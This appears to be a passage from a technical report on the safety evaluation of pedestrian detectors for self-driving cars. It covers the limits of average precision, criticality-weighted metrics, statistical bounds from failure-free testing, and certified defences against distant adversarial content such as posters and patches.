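A detector can pass a large test and still miss pedestrians thousands of times on the road. Suppose that one in 100,000 possible surroundings makes it miss a given pedestrian. A tester who runs it on 10,000 independent images has a 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 90%, chance of seeing no such failure. But 1,000 cars, each with one pedestrian in view at 30 frames a second, process a billion pedestrian-frames in a little over nine hours, and about 10,000 of those frames contain a miss. A search for harmful surroundings might succeed on every image, because it needs to find only one, and there are about ten for each pedestrian if each can appear in about a million settings, as in the earlier example.

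A failure rate of one in 100,000 lowers recall by 0.001 percentage points, which is too little for any accuracy score to show. Average precision can also hide failures that are much more common.

### What average precision averages over

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, define AP for a class *c* as the area under the curve of precision *P* against recall *R*:

AP<sub>c</sub> = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *P*<sub>c</sub>(*R*) d*R*

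Because AP combines precision and recall, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Suppose a detector has a precision of 0.90 at every recall level up to its maximum of 0.95. Its AP is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. In new surroundings it reports fewer false detections but also finds fewer people, so its precision rises to 0.95 and its maximum recall falls to 0.90. Its AP is still 0.855, although it now misses 10 of every 100 pedestrians instead of 5. This may partly explain why Faster R-CNN's misses more than tripled in ContextShift while its AP fell by only 11%.

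COCO's version of AP also averages over ten IoU thresholds, so a detector that draws tighter boxes can score higher even if it misses more people. For example, suppose detectors A and B are tested on 100 pedestrians and neither reports false detections. A finds 98 pedestrians, each with an IoU of 0.77, which passes six of the ten thresholds, so its AP is 0.98 × 0.6 ≈ 0.59. B finds 85, each with an IoU of 0.87, which passes eight thresholds, so its AP is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. B scores higher although it misses 15 pedestrians and A misses two.

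Confidence scores affect average precision (AP) only through how they rank the detections. If a change of surroundings halved every score in the test set, the ranking and AP would stay the same. But a car with a fixed threshold of 0.25 would discard every pedestrian detection that had scored between 0.25 and 0.5.

Because mAP averages AP over all classes, a large drop in one class can change it very little. With 80 classes, a 10-point drop in pedestrian AP lowers mAP by 0.125 points. Within a class, near and far objects count equally. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course. If only 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are in the car's path and within braking range,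 a detector can miss all 20 and still have 98% recall.

### Weighting objects by what a miss could cause

Several researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to the objects a car could hit. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate a weight κ between 0 and 1 for each object:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ<sub>d</sub>)(1 − κ<sub>r</sub>)(1 − κ<sub>t</sub>)

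Each of the three values equals 1 − (*x*/*Z*)², or 0 if *x* exceeds a chosen limit *Z*. For κ<sub>d</sub>, *x* is the object's present distance from the car. For κ<sub>r</sub>, *x* is the smallest distance the object will reach if it and the car keep their current velocities. For κ<sub>t</sub>, *x* is the time until the object reaches that distance.

Suppose a pedestrian is 40 m away and will come within 2 m of the car in 2.9 s. With limits of 50 m, 10 m and 8 s, the values for distance, closest approach and time are 0.36, 0.96 and 0.87, which give a κ of 0.997. A vehicle 40 m away that is moving off gets only the distance value, so its κ is 0.36. In a scene with this pedestrian and nine such vehicles, a detector that misses any one object has a recall of 90%. *Safety-weighted recall*, which is roughly the share of the total κ that the detector finds, is 76% if it misses the pedestrian and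 92% if it misses a vehicle.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. Safety-weighted AP ranked the detectors differently from ordinary AP in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the car's true centre, and in 1,425 when it had to lie within 4 m. Seven of the nine detectors build on the same lidar network, so some of the ranking differences may reflect small differences in score. The weighted score was also generally higher than AP, because it discounts distant objects that are hard to detect. A supplier could pick the limits that suit its detector, so a project should derive them from the car's speed and braking distance before anyone sees the results.

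Gamerdinger and colleagues weight their score heavily toward the worst miss. They multiply each object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision, then count the worst result 16 times and the second-worst four times. In a scene with ten equally critical objects, one miss with a severity of 0.9 lowers the score from 1 to about 0.49, assuming that detected objects add no penalty. However, their rule for pedestrians looks too narrow, because it treats a person walking at normal speed as fully critical only within 5 to 6 m of the car. If people farther away do not count, missing the pedestrian 40 m ahead would not lower the score until the car, which needs about 21 m to stop, was too close to stop in time.

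*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further and lets a single miss set the score to zero. In its example from KITTI, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false detections, so precision is 100% and recall is 55.6%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill, so the score is 0. The rule is harsh, but it prevents well-detected cars from offsetting a missed cyclist.

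Other measures use physical quantities. Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid an object that the detector has missed. For a pedestrian crossing the road, this reduces to

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance and *t* a reaction time of 0.3 s. At 50 km/h and 40 m, the car needs 2.7 m/s². After a miss of 15 frames it needs 3.3 m/s², and after 1.4 s it needs 5.9 m/s². In tests on two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues had chosen for critical ones. A long miss is not always a severe one, either. In one recording, a detector that combined camera and lidar had no box for a vehicle in its own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

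*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a simpler filter. Its version of AP counts only objects in plain view that significantly affect the planned motion. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses USC, the coverage measure described earlier, which needs no access to the planner.

All these scores change how much a recorded miss counts, but none measures performance in surroundings that the test set lacks. If a detector misses pedestrians only beside a poster that is absent from the test set, it still gets a perfect result on every score.

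### Perception errors that mislead a planner

Many changes in the detections make no difference to how the car drives. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and passed its output to a simple braking controller, which keeps speed, decelerates or brakes hard depending on which objects overlap a 2.4 m wide corridor in front of the car. A loss function penalises too little braking, needless braking and changes of command. The higher resolution changed this loss in 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames (8%).

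When the higher resolution changed the driving loss, it increased the loss in 34% to 62% of cases across four datasets and several controllers and planners. In one frame, the detector found a bus it had missed at low resolution, but the system wrongly placed the bus in the car's path, and the controller braked hard. Detection scores were a poor guide to such cases. On 25% to 51% of the nuScenes frames where both the detection score and the driving loss changed, one improved while the other got worse.

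Cong and Luong studied single decisions and changes in resolution, so the 8% does not apply directly to posters. But their results suggest that counting every lost detection as a hazard would overstate the danger, and that the size of the drop in a detection score cannot be used to tell which losses matter.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) adds hypothetical objects to a planner's input to find where an object would make the planner brake, then concentrates the detector on those regions. The system identified braking episodes about as well as one that processed whole frames, while using 3.6 to 5.1 times fewer pixels. A test team could use the same technique to choose which pedestrians to include in a test for interference.

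Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that barely lower the detection score but still cause a collision. They used two planners in five simulated traffic scenarios and altered the list of detected vehicles directly, without changing any camera image. Their search has three steps:

1. Remove one vehicle from the list for the whole run and check whether the car collides.
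2. If it does, shorten the gap to the briefest one that still causes a collision.
3. Restore more detections at random and add small position errors, keeping a change only if the score rises and the collision still happens.

In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 cm were enough to cause a collision, even though perception in this run had a nuScenes detection score of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful errors left this score above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's scores on real scenes.

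Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors caused no collision in any scenario.

### What a test without failures can show

A run of 100 samples without a failure excludes, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, since a detector with a higher failure rate would pass even less often:

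(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The test of 10,000 images at the start of this section therefore supports a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate of one in 100,000. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 6.3/*n* with two.

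A common approximation for the upper bound on a detector's failure rate is badly wrong when testing finds no failures. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for connecting the safety of the whole car to the performance of its perception. It calculates the bound as *m* + *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*), where *m* is the observed failure rate, *N* the number of test frames and *z* a constant set by the confidence level, and describes this as acceptable for more than 30 frames. If *m* is 0, the bound is also 0, whereas the exact calculation for 50 frames without a failure gives about 6%.

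A large developer could collect three million independent encounters. If a car in a city meets a new pedestrian in new surroundings once a minute, 100 cars driving ten hours a day would need 50 days. Noticing the failures is harder. When a detector misses somebody, its log contains no sign of that person, so another sensor or a human reviewer has to check each encounter. Even a miss rate of one in a million may be too high. A fleet of 10,000 such cars would have six million encounters a day, so a detector with that rate would miss about six pedestrians a day.

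### Frames that share a cause

The rule of three requires independent trials, and successive video frames are not independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in 10 billion. If one lasting cause, such as a poster, produces all the misses, the probability is close to 1%, because whenever the detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame, it also does so in the next four.

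Real misses have both lasting and independent causes, and the lasting ones largely determine the probability of several misses in a row, even when they are rare. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the time and posters cause a tenth of those misses, preventing detection throughout 0.1% of encounters. If the other misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is about 0.1%, ten million times what it would be if all misses were independent.

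Salay and colleagues build this distinction into their safety argument. They split the probability of a crash into three factors: how often the hazardous traffic situation arises, how often the detector then produces a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. They calculate the second factor separately for each condition that affects perception. In rain, they treat errors in successive frames as independent and multiply their probabilities. They do not assume independence when the reflective surface of an oncoming car causes the errors, because the surface stays the same from frame to frame. The same reasoning applies to a poster. However, the method only helps if someone has identified posters as a condition. Otherwise, the misses they cause are counted in the "nominal" group, where an engineer might well assume independence.

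Simulations also indicate that the length of gaps in detection matters more than the average detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations in which a car followed another vehicle and detected it at varying rates. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the intervals without a detection had a much larger effect.

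Shared causes reduce the value of test data in the same way. If each encounter lasts 60 frames, three million frames contain only 50,000 encounters. With no failures, the bound is then 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000, which is 60 times weaker than a bound calculated from the frame count. Encounters can also share a cause. If a thousand pedestrians walk past the same poster, the data contain a thousand samples of pedestrians but only one of posters. Cong and Luong avoid the worst of this problem by calculating uncertainty from whole scenes, sequences or recordings rather than single frames. For interference, a test team should also count how many different surroundings the data contain.

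### When the road differs from the test

Suppose that a detector has passed three million encounters, and that a share *s* of later encounters then includes content from outside the test distribution, such as a new advertising campaign. The overall failure rate becomes

(1 − *s*) · *p*<sub>old</sub> + *s* · *p*<sub>new</sub>.

The test limits *p*<sub>old</sub> to one in a million but sets no limit on *p*<sub>new</sub>, which could in principle be 1. If the new posters appear in 1% of encounters, the test can only guarantee a failure rate of at most about 1%. Without further assumptions, a guarantee near one in a million requires unobserved content to appear in fewer than about one encounter in a million, and every city changes more than that.

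Everyone expects *p*<sub>new</sub> to be well below 1, because detectors cope with most new posters. But this expectation is based on experience with other posters, so an assessor has to argue separately that the new ones are similar enough to those.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how much confidence road data can justify. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires an assessor to state only a few beliefs about the software. The method then calculates the lowest confidence given by any set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs. Their example is a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes.

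One calculation allowed for doubt that successive results are independent. Of the models compared, the one that assumed full independence gave the most optimistic result. In the others, confidence first rose as failure-free results accumulated, but then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures is also what one would expect from poor software that has met only easy conditions. A fleet that drives the same streets all year could collect hundreds of millions of failure-free frames that provide little evidence about a street with different posters.

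Missing detail in the records can also make an assessment too optimistic, even when the method is conservative. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and calculate how many further correct decisions would restore 95% confidence. The answer is about 10 trillion if the log shows whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm, but about a thousand times fewer if the log records only that a failure occurred. These numbers are based on an illustrative target of about one failure in 10 billion decisions and do not apply to any real car.

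Salako and Muhammad mention that logs may also omit the operating conditions, which matters most for posters. If a log only counts missed frames, 60 scattered misses look the same as one pedestrian the detector missed for two seconds. A useful record would include the length of each miss and an image of the surroundings. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant changes to the software or the driving environment, so a retrained detector or a move to another city requires a new assessment.

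### The case against designing for the worst case

Some engineers would object that optimised worst cases are irrelevant if they never occur. The noise in the butterfly effect study does not look like any real roadside object, and a search that can choose every pixel tries images no camera will ever record. Sadeghi and colleagues give this view some support. When they made small random changes to their harmful perception errors, most of the collisions soon disappeared, while the detection scores stayed high for longer. The failures were therefore relatively isolated, and a car might make similar errors many times without colliding.

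However, the same study found that, under a statistical model of the detector's typical errors, the harmful ones were fairly likely, in the 95th to 99th percentile of real scenes. Each one may be isolated, but there could be very many of them, and the researchers could not calculate their total probability. They conclude that nobody can show whether it exceeds a given safety limit. Even if the errors are isolated among lists of boxes, the images that cause them may not be isolated. The reusable pattern for PSANet described earlier worked in hundreds of scenes, so at least some harmful image changes are not isolated.

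A stronger objection is that protection could cause more misses than it prevents. Suppose a redesign removes all distant influence but lowers recall from 95% to 94%. In 100,000 encounters, it would prevent one miss due to harmful surroundings and add 1,000 ordinary ones. If the two kinds of miss were equally dangerous, the redesign would be a serious mistake. Nobody has established that protection lowers recall this much in a driving detector, but wide context did make Nakka and Salzmann's segmentation networks more accurate, so the worry is reasonable.

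But the two kinds of miss are probably not equally dangerous. Many of the 1,000 might last only a frame or two, which a tracker can bridge, while a poster can hide a person from the detector during the whole approach. The comparison should therefore count encounters with more than 15 consecutive misses near the car's path. The redesign might still do worse on that count, and if it does, the project should reject it and look for protection elsewhere in the car.

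A requirement that covers every possible image may also be unattainable for a detector that uses wide context. If a project insists on it, there could be no detector to approve, or people could ignore the requirement. It makes more sense to reserve the strictest standard for the hazards that need it.

### Which hazards need which evidence

The right standard depends on how long a missed detection lasts, whether it can affect the car's path, and whether the surroundings occur by chance or a person chose them.

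| Hazard | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Missed objects that cannot affect the planned path | AP or ordinary recall |
| Brief, scattered misses near the path | Recall weighted by relevance, and tests of the tracker |
| Lasting misses near the path caused by ordinary scenery | A statistical bound over independent encounters and varied surroundings |
| Lasting misses caused by scenery that appears after the test | A limit on distant influence that holds for any content, or monitoring and new tests |
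| A poster designed to hide pedestrians | A worst-case search, and a proof for any claim that no such poster exists |

For ordinary scenery, a search can still find weaknesses, but its success rate should not be used to calculate risk. That rate should be used when the threat is a designed poster, because even three million clean encounters then provide almost no evidence of safety.

A project also has to decide what to do when a search finds a harmful change to the input. If the change is noise spread over half the frame, that is a reason to examine the network but probably not to stop a release. If it is a printable, poster-sized pattern that hides pedestrians in many scenes and from many viewpoints, a single example is enough to reject the detector for use without other protection, however high its average score.

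## Limiting distant influence and proving the limit

Searching for a harmful poster and finding none does not prove that none exists. To rule one out, engineers need a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that no change in a stated set can alter the detector's output in a stated way. Most certificates cover only very small changes to the whole image, so they do not cover a new poster, which is a large change to a small part of the image.

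Some of the methods below calculate the effect of a set of changes, and others redesign the detector so that distant content matters less.

| Method | Guarantee | Changes covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | A box for the object stays above a set confidence | A stated range for each pixel, narrow in practice | Heavy computation, even for a very small detector |
| Median smoothing | Scores and box edges stay within calculated limits | Small total change anywhere in the image | About 2,000 detector runs per image |
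| Small receptive fields | The detector finds part of the object, or the system raises an alert | Any content in a limited area | No certificate for most objects, some false alerts |
| Masks and crops | The object is still found | Any content that a mask or crop removes | Extra detector runs, lost context |
| Lipschitz constraints | None yet for a complete detector | Small total change, tested only by attacks | Double the training time, sometimes accuracy |
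| Training against context | None | Changes like those used in training | Extra training, possibly lost context |

### Passing intervals through the network

*Bound propagation* replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates which outputs are possible. To model a distant change, pixels inside the protected region keep their exact values, and every pixel outside it gets the full range from 0 to 1.

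Each layer then turns its input intervals into output intervals. A weighted sum *y* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> + *b* is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the top. It is highest in the opposite case. ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, replaces any negative end of an interval with 0. The last layer gives an interval for the pedestrian's score. If the lower end is above the confidence threshold, no permitted change can push the score below the threshold.

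The calculated interval always contains every possible score, but it can be far too wide. Suppose that *p* = 0.8 is the evidence in the pedestrian's own pixels and *d*, between 0 and 1, is the brightness of the poster. A tiny network computes the score in three steps:

1. *h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(2*p* + *d*), which lies between 1.6 and 2.6
2. *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*p* + *d*), which lies between 0.8 and 1.8
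3. score = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>, which the intervals place between 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 and 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8

The true score is always 0.8 because *d* cancels out. The intervals don't reflect this because they are computed as if *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> could vary independently. With a threshold of 0.25, the proof fails even though the poster has no effect on the score.

Modern tools reduce this problem in two ways. They can express each bound as a formula in the inputs, so that (1.6 + *d*) − (0.8 + *d*) gives exactly 0.8. They can also split the problem into cases, such as *d* below 0.5 and *d* above 0.5. The bounds on the score are then 0.3 and 1.3 in each case, which is enough for the proof. But each further split can double the number of cases. Splitting the range of each of 20 pixels once gives about a million cases, and the poster has 60,000 pixels. For larger networks,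 tools usually split on whether individual units are active, but the number of cases can grow just as fast.

### How large a detector the tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an annual contest between verification tools. One of its benchmarks is an object detector, a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller feature extractor. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 boxes in total. Its developers trained it on deliberately disturbed images to make it more robust.

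In each of 72 problems, the tools had to prove that under any bounded perturbation of the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a preset threshold.

| Tool | Properties reported as proven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 98.6% |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 84.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 72.2% |
| PyRAT | 40 | 55.6% |

NNV came first with 71 properties reported as proven, but these may not all be proofs. The tool has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results do not show which mode it used. On an image-classifier benchmark, it reported 190 properties as proven, but the organisers counted 19 of these as wrong after allowing for rounding differences between computers. No tool found a counterexample to NNV's claims on the detector benchmark, though its claims beyond α,β-CROWN's 61 remain unconfirmed. Those 61 are more reliable,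 since the organisers recorded no wrong result for α,β-CROWN in the main part of the competition. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the detector benchmark.

An automotive frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels has 767 times as many pixels as these images. If the software shrank the frame to 52 pixels wide, the pedestrian 40 m ahead would be about one pixel wide and three high.

Parameter count alone does not determine whether a proof succeeds. For VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Networks that use attention seem harder to verify. On two very small vision transformers with inputs of 32 × 32 pixels, the best tool proved 125 of 200 properties, although each pixel value could change by only 1/255. The 200 properties exclude the easiest cases, so this result understates what the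 tool can do. However, a proof that covers a poster would need intervals more than a hundred times as wide.

The YOLO benchmark also covers only the network's raw output. A car maker would still have to show that non-maximum suppression and any cap on the number of boxes cannot remove the surviving box.

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) found that verifying a detector for sonar images took too much computation. One of their properties resembles a requirement against distant changes, because it restricts where the image may change. Pixels in chosen horizontal lines may darken, all others stay the same, and the detector must keep the object's box and class. They couldn't verify this even for a version of YOLOX-Nano, a small detector. Instead, they searched for counterexamples and treated the property as satisfied if two minutes of searching found none, which doesn't prove that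 none exist.

### Bounding the box as well as the score

Even if a detection's score is certified, its box can still move away from the pedestrian. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Cohen and colleagues that bounds the worst-case IoU of single-object detectors. Bound propagation gives an interval for each edge of the box, and a further calculation finds the lowest IoU that these intervals allow.

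Suppose each edge of the pedestrian's 40 × 100 box can move by up to 10 pixels. In the worst case, all four edges move inwards and leave a box of 20 × 80, with an IoU of 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.40. Plain interval arithmetic gives a much lower figure, 1,600 / (4,000 + 7,200 − 1,600) = 0.17, because it combines the smallest possible overlap, 1,600, with the largest possible predicted area, 60 × 120 = 7,200. No single box can have both values, so the worst-case IoU has to be calculated from all four edges together.

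If the edges can move by only 2 pixels, the worst IoU is 3,456 / 4,000 = 0.86. Any guaranteed IoU of at least 0.8 would satisfy the box condition in the pedestrian scene's requirement. A box with that IoU covers the whole pedestrian when enlarged by a factor of 1.5, and its enlarged area is at most 1.5² / 0.8 = 2.8 times that of the reference box, below the limit of three.

Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128 × 128 pixels, about six times the area of the competition's images. Lébé and colleagues consider such methods still too limited for large detectors and datasets. A runway detector for landing aircraft is also an easier case than a pedestrian detector, because it usually has only one object to find.

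### Median smoothing

*Median smoothing*, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2020, runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the median of each output. The smoothed left edge of the pedestrian's box, for example, is the median of the left edges from all the copies. The method treats the detector as a black box, so it works with networks of any size or design.

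The guarantee depends on the *L2 size* of a change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the change has an L2 size of at most ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the outputs for the original image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, the percentiles are Φ(−1) = 15.9% and Φ(1) = 84.1%.

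The bounds hold because changing the image only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. A shift of one standard deviation of the noise can raise the probability of an outcome from 15.9% to at most 50%. Suppose that 15.9% of 2,000 copies, or 318, give the pedestrian a score below 0.31. After any change of size 0.25, which is one standard deviation here, at most half the copies can score below 0.31. The median score therefore stays at or above 0.31, which is above the detection threshold of 0.25. A real certificate uses a rank slightly below 318, counting from the lowest score, to allow for sampling error.

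This works for a small change anywhere in the image, near or far. A new poster, however, is far outside the permitted size. Altering a patch of 100 × 100 pixels by 0.5 in each of its three colour values gives a size of

0.5 × √30,000 ≈ 87,

almost 350 times the 0.25 in the example. A change of size 0.25 spread evenly over the same patch would alter each value by 0.0014, about a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image. For a change of 87, the formula gives percentiles of practically 0% and 100%, so the bounds allow any output that the detector can produce.

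More noise would widen the guarantee, but returning to the 15.9th percentile would take a standard deviation of 87 times the full brightness range, which would destroy the image. Engineers could add this noise only outside the protected region, and the same formula would hold for changes made only there. But noise this strong erases the distant scene, so painting it black would give the same protection with a single run.

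Smoothing is also slow. Lébé and colleagues report that its inventors used 2,000 detector runs for each smoothed detection. At 30 frames a second, a single camera would need 60,000 runs every second.

### Features that see only a small area

If no feature near the pedestrian can see the poster, the proof does not have to consider what the poster shows. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, build a certificate on this idea. They wanted to prevent an attacker from hiding an object with a printed patch, and they cite an experiment in which a physical patch did so from far away. Their system has three parts:

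1. An ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, predicts boxes.
2. A second network with small receptive fields marks the places in the image where it finds evidence of any object.
3. A comparison step checks whether the boxes account for the marked places. If it finds a cluster of marked places without a box, the system raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the detector's boxes.

A patch has to defeat both networks to hide a pedestrian without an alert. The second network, BagNet-33, is a version of ResNet-50 with many 3 × 3 kernels reduced to 1 × 1, which shrinks the receptive field from 483 to 33 pixels. Its neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart.

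For a field of *r* = 33 and a stride of *s* = 8, a patch that spans pixels *x*<sub>min</sub> to *x*<sub>max</sub> can affect only the feature columns from ⌊(*x*<sub>min</sub> − *r* + 1)/*s*⌋ to ⌊*x*<sub>max</sub>/*s*⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a patch from pixel 100 to pixel 131:

- first column: ⌊(100 − 33 + 1)/8⌋ = ⌊8.5⌋ = 8
- last column: ⌊131/8⌋ = ⌊16.4⌋ = 16

The same limit applies to the rows, so a patch of 32 × 32 pixels can affect at most 9 × 9 = 81 of the 48 × 48 = 2,304 features in an image of 416 × 416 pixels, or 3.5%. In the original ResNet-50, the receptive field is wider than the image, so a patch in the centre could affect every feature.

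Every feature contributes evidence for each class of object, and the system replaces negative evidence with 0. The worst that a patch can do is therefore to reduce the evidence from the affected features to 0. The certificate follows from a calculation on the unchanged image:

1. Choose a position for the patch and set the evidence from all features it can affect to 0.
2. Add up the remaining evidence in windows of 8 × 8 features and mark the places where the total exceeds a threshold.
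3. Check whether the marked places inside the object's box still form a cluster.
4. Repeat this for every permitted position.

If the cluster survives every time and the ordinary detector finds the object in the unchanged image, no picture on the patch can hide the object without triggering an alert. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, and it does not depend on how the ordinary detector works.

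### Certified recall by patch position

*Certified recall* is the share of objects for which this proof succeeds. Xiang and Mittal calculated it on 500 images from each of three datasets, with a 32 × 32 pixel patch, which covers 0.6% of the image. The table gives their results with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector. They set its confidence threshold so that it found 80% of the objects in unchanged images, or 60% for COCO.

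| Dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

On KITTI driving images, moving the patch away from the object nearly triples the share of certified objects, but that share is still less than a third. The detector may also find the other objects despite many patches, since a failed proof does not show that a harmful patch exists.

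The far patch does not explain why that share is low. Each location in the second network's map depends only on windows that contain it, and these extend seven features in each direction. Xiang and Mittal call a patch "far" if it is at least eight features away from the object, so a far patch cannot change the evidence for the object. Their test with two patches on 50 PASCAL VOC images fits this. Certified recall stayed at 27.3% for far patches, whatever their size or number, while for patches on the object it fell from 8.7% with one patch to 3.1% with two of the same size.

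The low share comes from the second network, which finds too little evidence for most objects even in unchanged images. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on unchanged images raised the share for far patches on KITTI only from 30.6% to 32.0%.

The same reasoning extends the certificate from one patch to everything beyond a fixed distance. That distance is at most 95 pixels from the edge of the object's box, counting seven features at a stride of 8 pixels, the receptive field and rounding. Xiang and Mittal resized KITTI images to a width of 740 pixels, so 95 pixels correspond to about 250 in a frame 1,920 pixels wide. If an object has a far-patch certificate, everything beyond that distance could change at once, including the poster 900 pixels away, and the system would still report something at the object's location or raise an alert.

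That outcome is weaker than the requirement for the pedestrian scene. The box may cover only part of the person. Its class may also be wrong, because the second network does not keep track of classes. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car can stop for an object whatever its class. This is reasonable for an obstacle in the lane, but less so for a pedestrian at the kerb, whose next movement the planner has to predict.

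The ordinary detector's AP on KITTI fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 92.4%. False alerts occurred on 1.7% of unchanged KITTI images, which would amount to one every two seconds at 30 frames a second. Xiang and Mittal chose their settings to keep this rate low. A lower evidence threshold would certify more objects but raise more false alerts. The two networks take about 56 milliseconds per image on two graphics processors, and nearly twice as long on one.

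### Masks and crops

Engineers can also remove distant content before running the detector. ObjectSeeker, a later method from the same research group, draws several vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blanks out one side of each line at a time, and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. If the pedestrian is on the left and the poster on the right, one of the vertical lines separates them. When ObjectSeeker blanks out everything to the right of that line, the result cannot depend on what the poster shows.

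The system combines the boxes from the masked images with those from the full image. It certifies a pedestrian if, for every permitted position of the patch, at least one mask removes the whole patch and the detector still finds the person. Unlike the method with small receptive fields, this works with any detector and returns a box instead of an alert. But ten vertical lines with two sides each require 20 extra detector runs, and every run can add ghost detections. The requirement also permits harmful content on both sides of the pedestrian, which a mask on one side of a single line cannot fully remove.

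Small crops limit the influence of distant changes on all sides. If the software divides the frame into overlapping tiles of 480 × 480 pixels, spaced 240 pixels apart, it needs 28 tiles, which together contain 3.1 times as many pixels as the frame. Any box up to 240 pixels wide and high fits inside at least one tile. If the detector processes each tile separately, the pedestrian's score in a tile cannot depend on anything more than 440 pixels to the side, because the tile ends there. This limit holds for any network, including a transformer with full attention.

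As with any crops, later steps must not let one tile affect another, as a shared cap on the number of boxes would. Large objects also need separate handling. A pedestrian 8 m away is about 500 pixels high, too large for any tile, so the software needs a second set of tiles cut from a smaller version of the frame. Each of these tiles covers more of the scene, and the limit on distance grows in proportion.

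Masking and cropping both remove context that the detector may have learned to use, so its accuracy on masked or cropped images depends on training with similar images. In ContextShift, detectors missed more objects even when the background was a plain colour.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the size of the change in its input:

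‖*g*(*x* + δ) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L* ‖δ‖

For a chain of layers, *L* is at most the product of the layers' individual constants. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, the whole network might multiply it by about a million. Keeping every layer's constant at 1 limits *L* to at most 1.

Lébé and colleagues applied this to SSD, a convolutional one-stage detector. In their version, LipSSD, almost every layer has a constant of 1. To achieve this, they adjust the weights of each convolution so that it preserves the size of its input as far as possible, and they replace the activation and pooling functions with suitable alternatives. They leave the part that calculates box positions unconstrained because it is unclear how well networks with this constraint can predict continuous values such as coordinates. A variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers, which gives up some robustness for accuracy on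 ordinary images.

The detectors were tested on KITTI with an attack designed to make objects vanish. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

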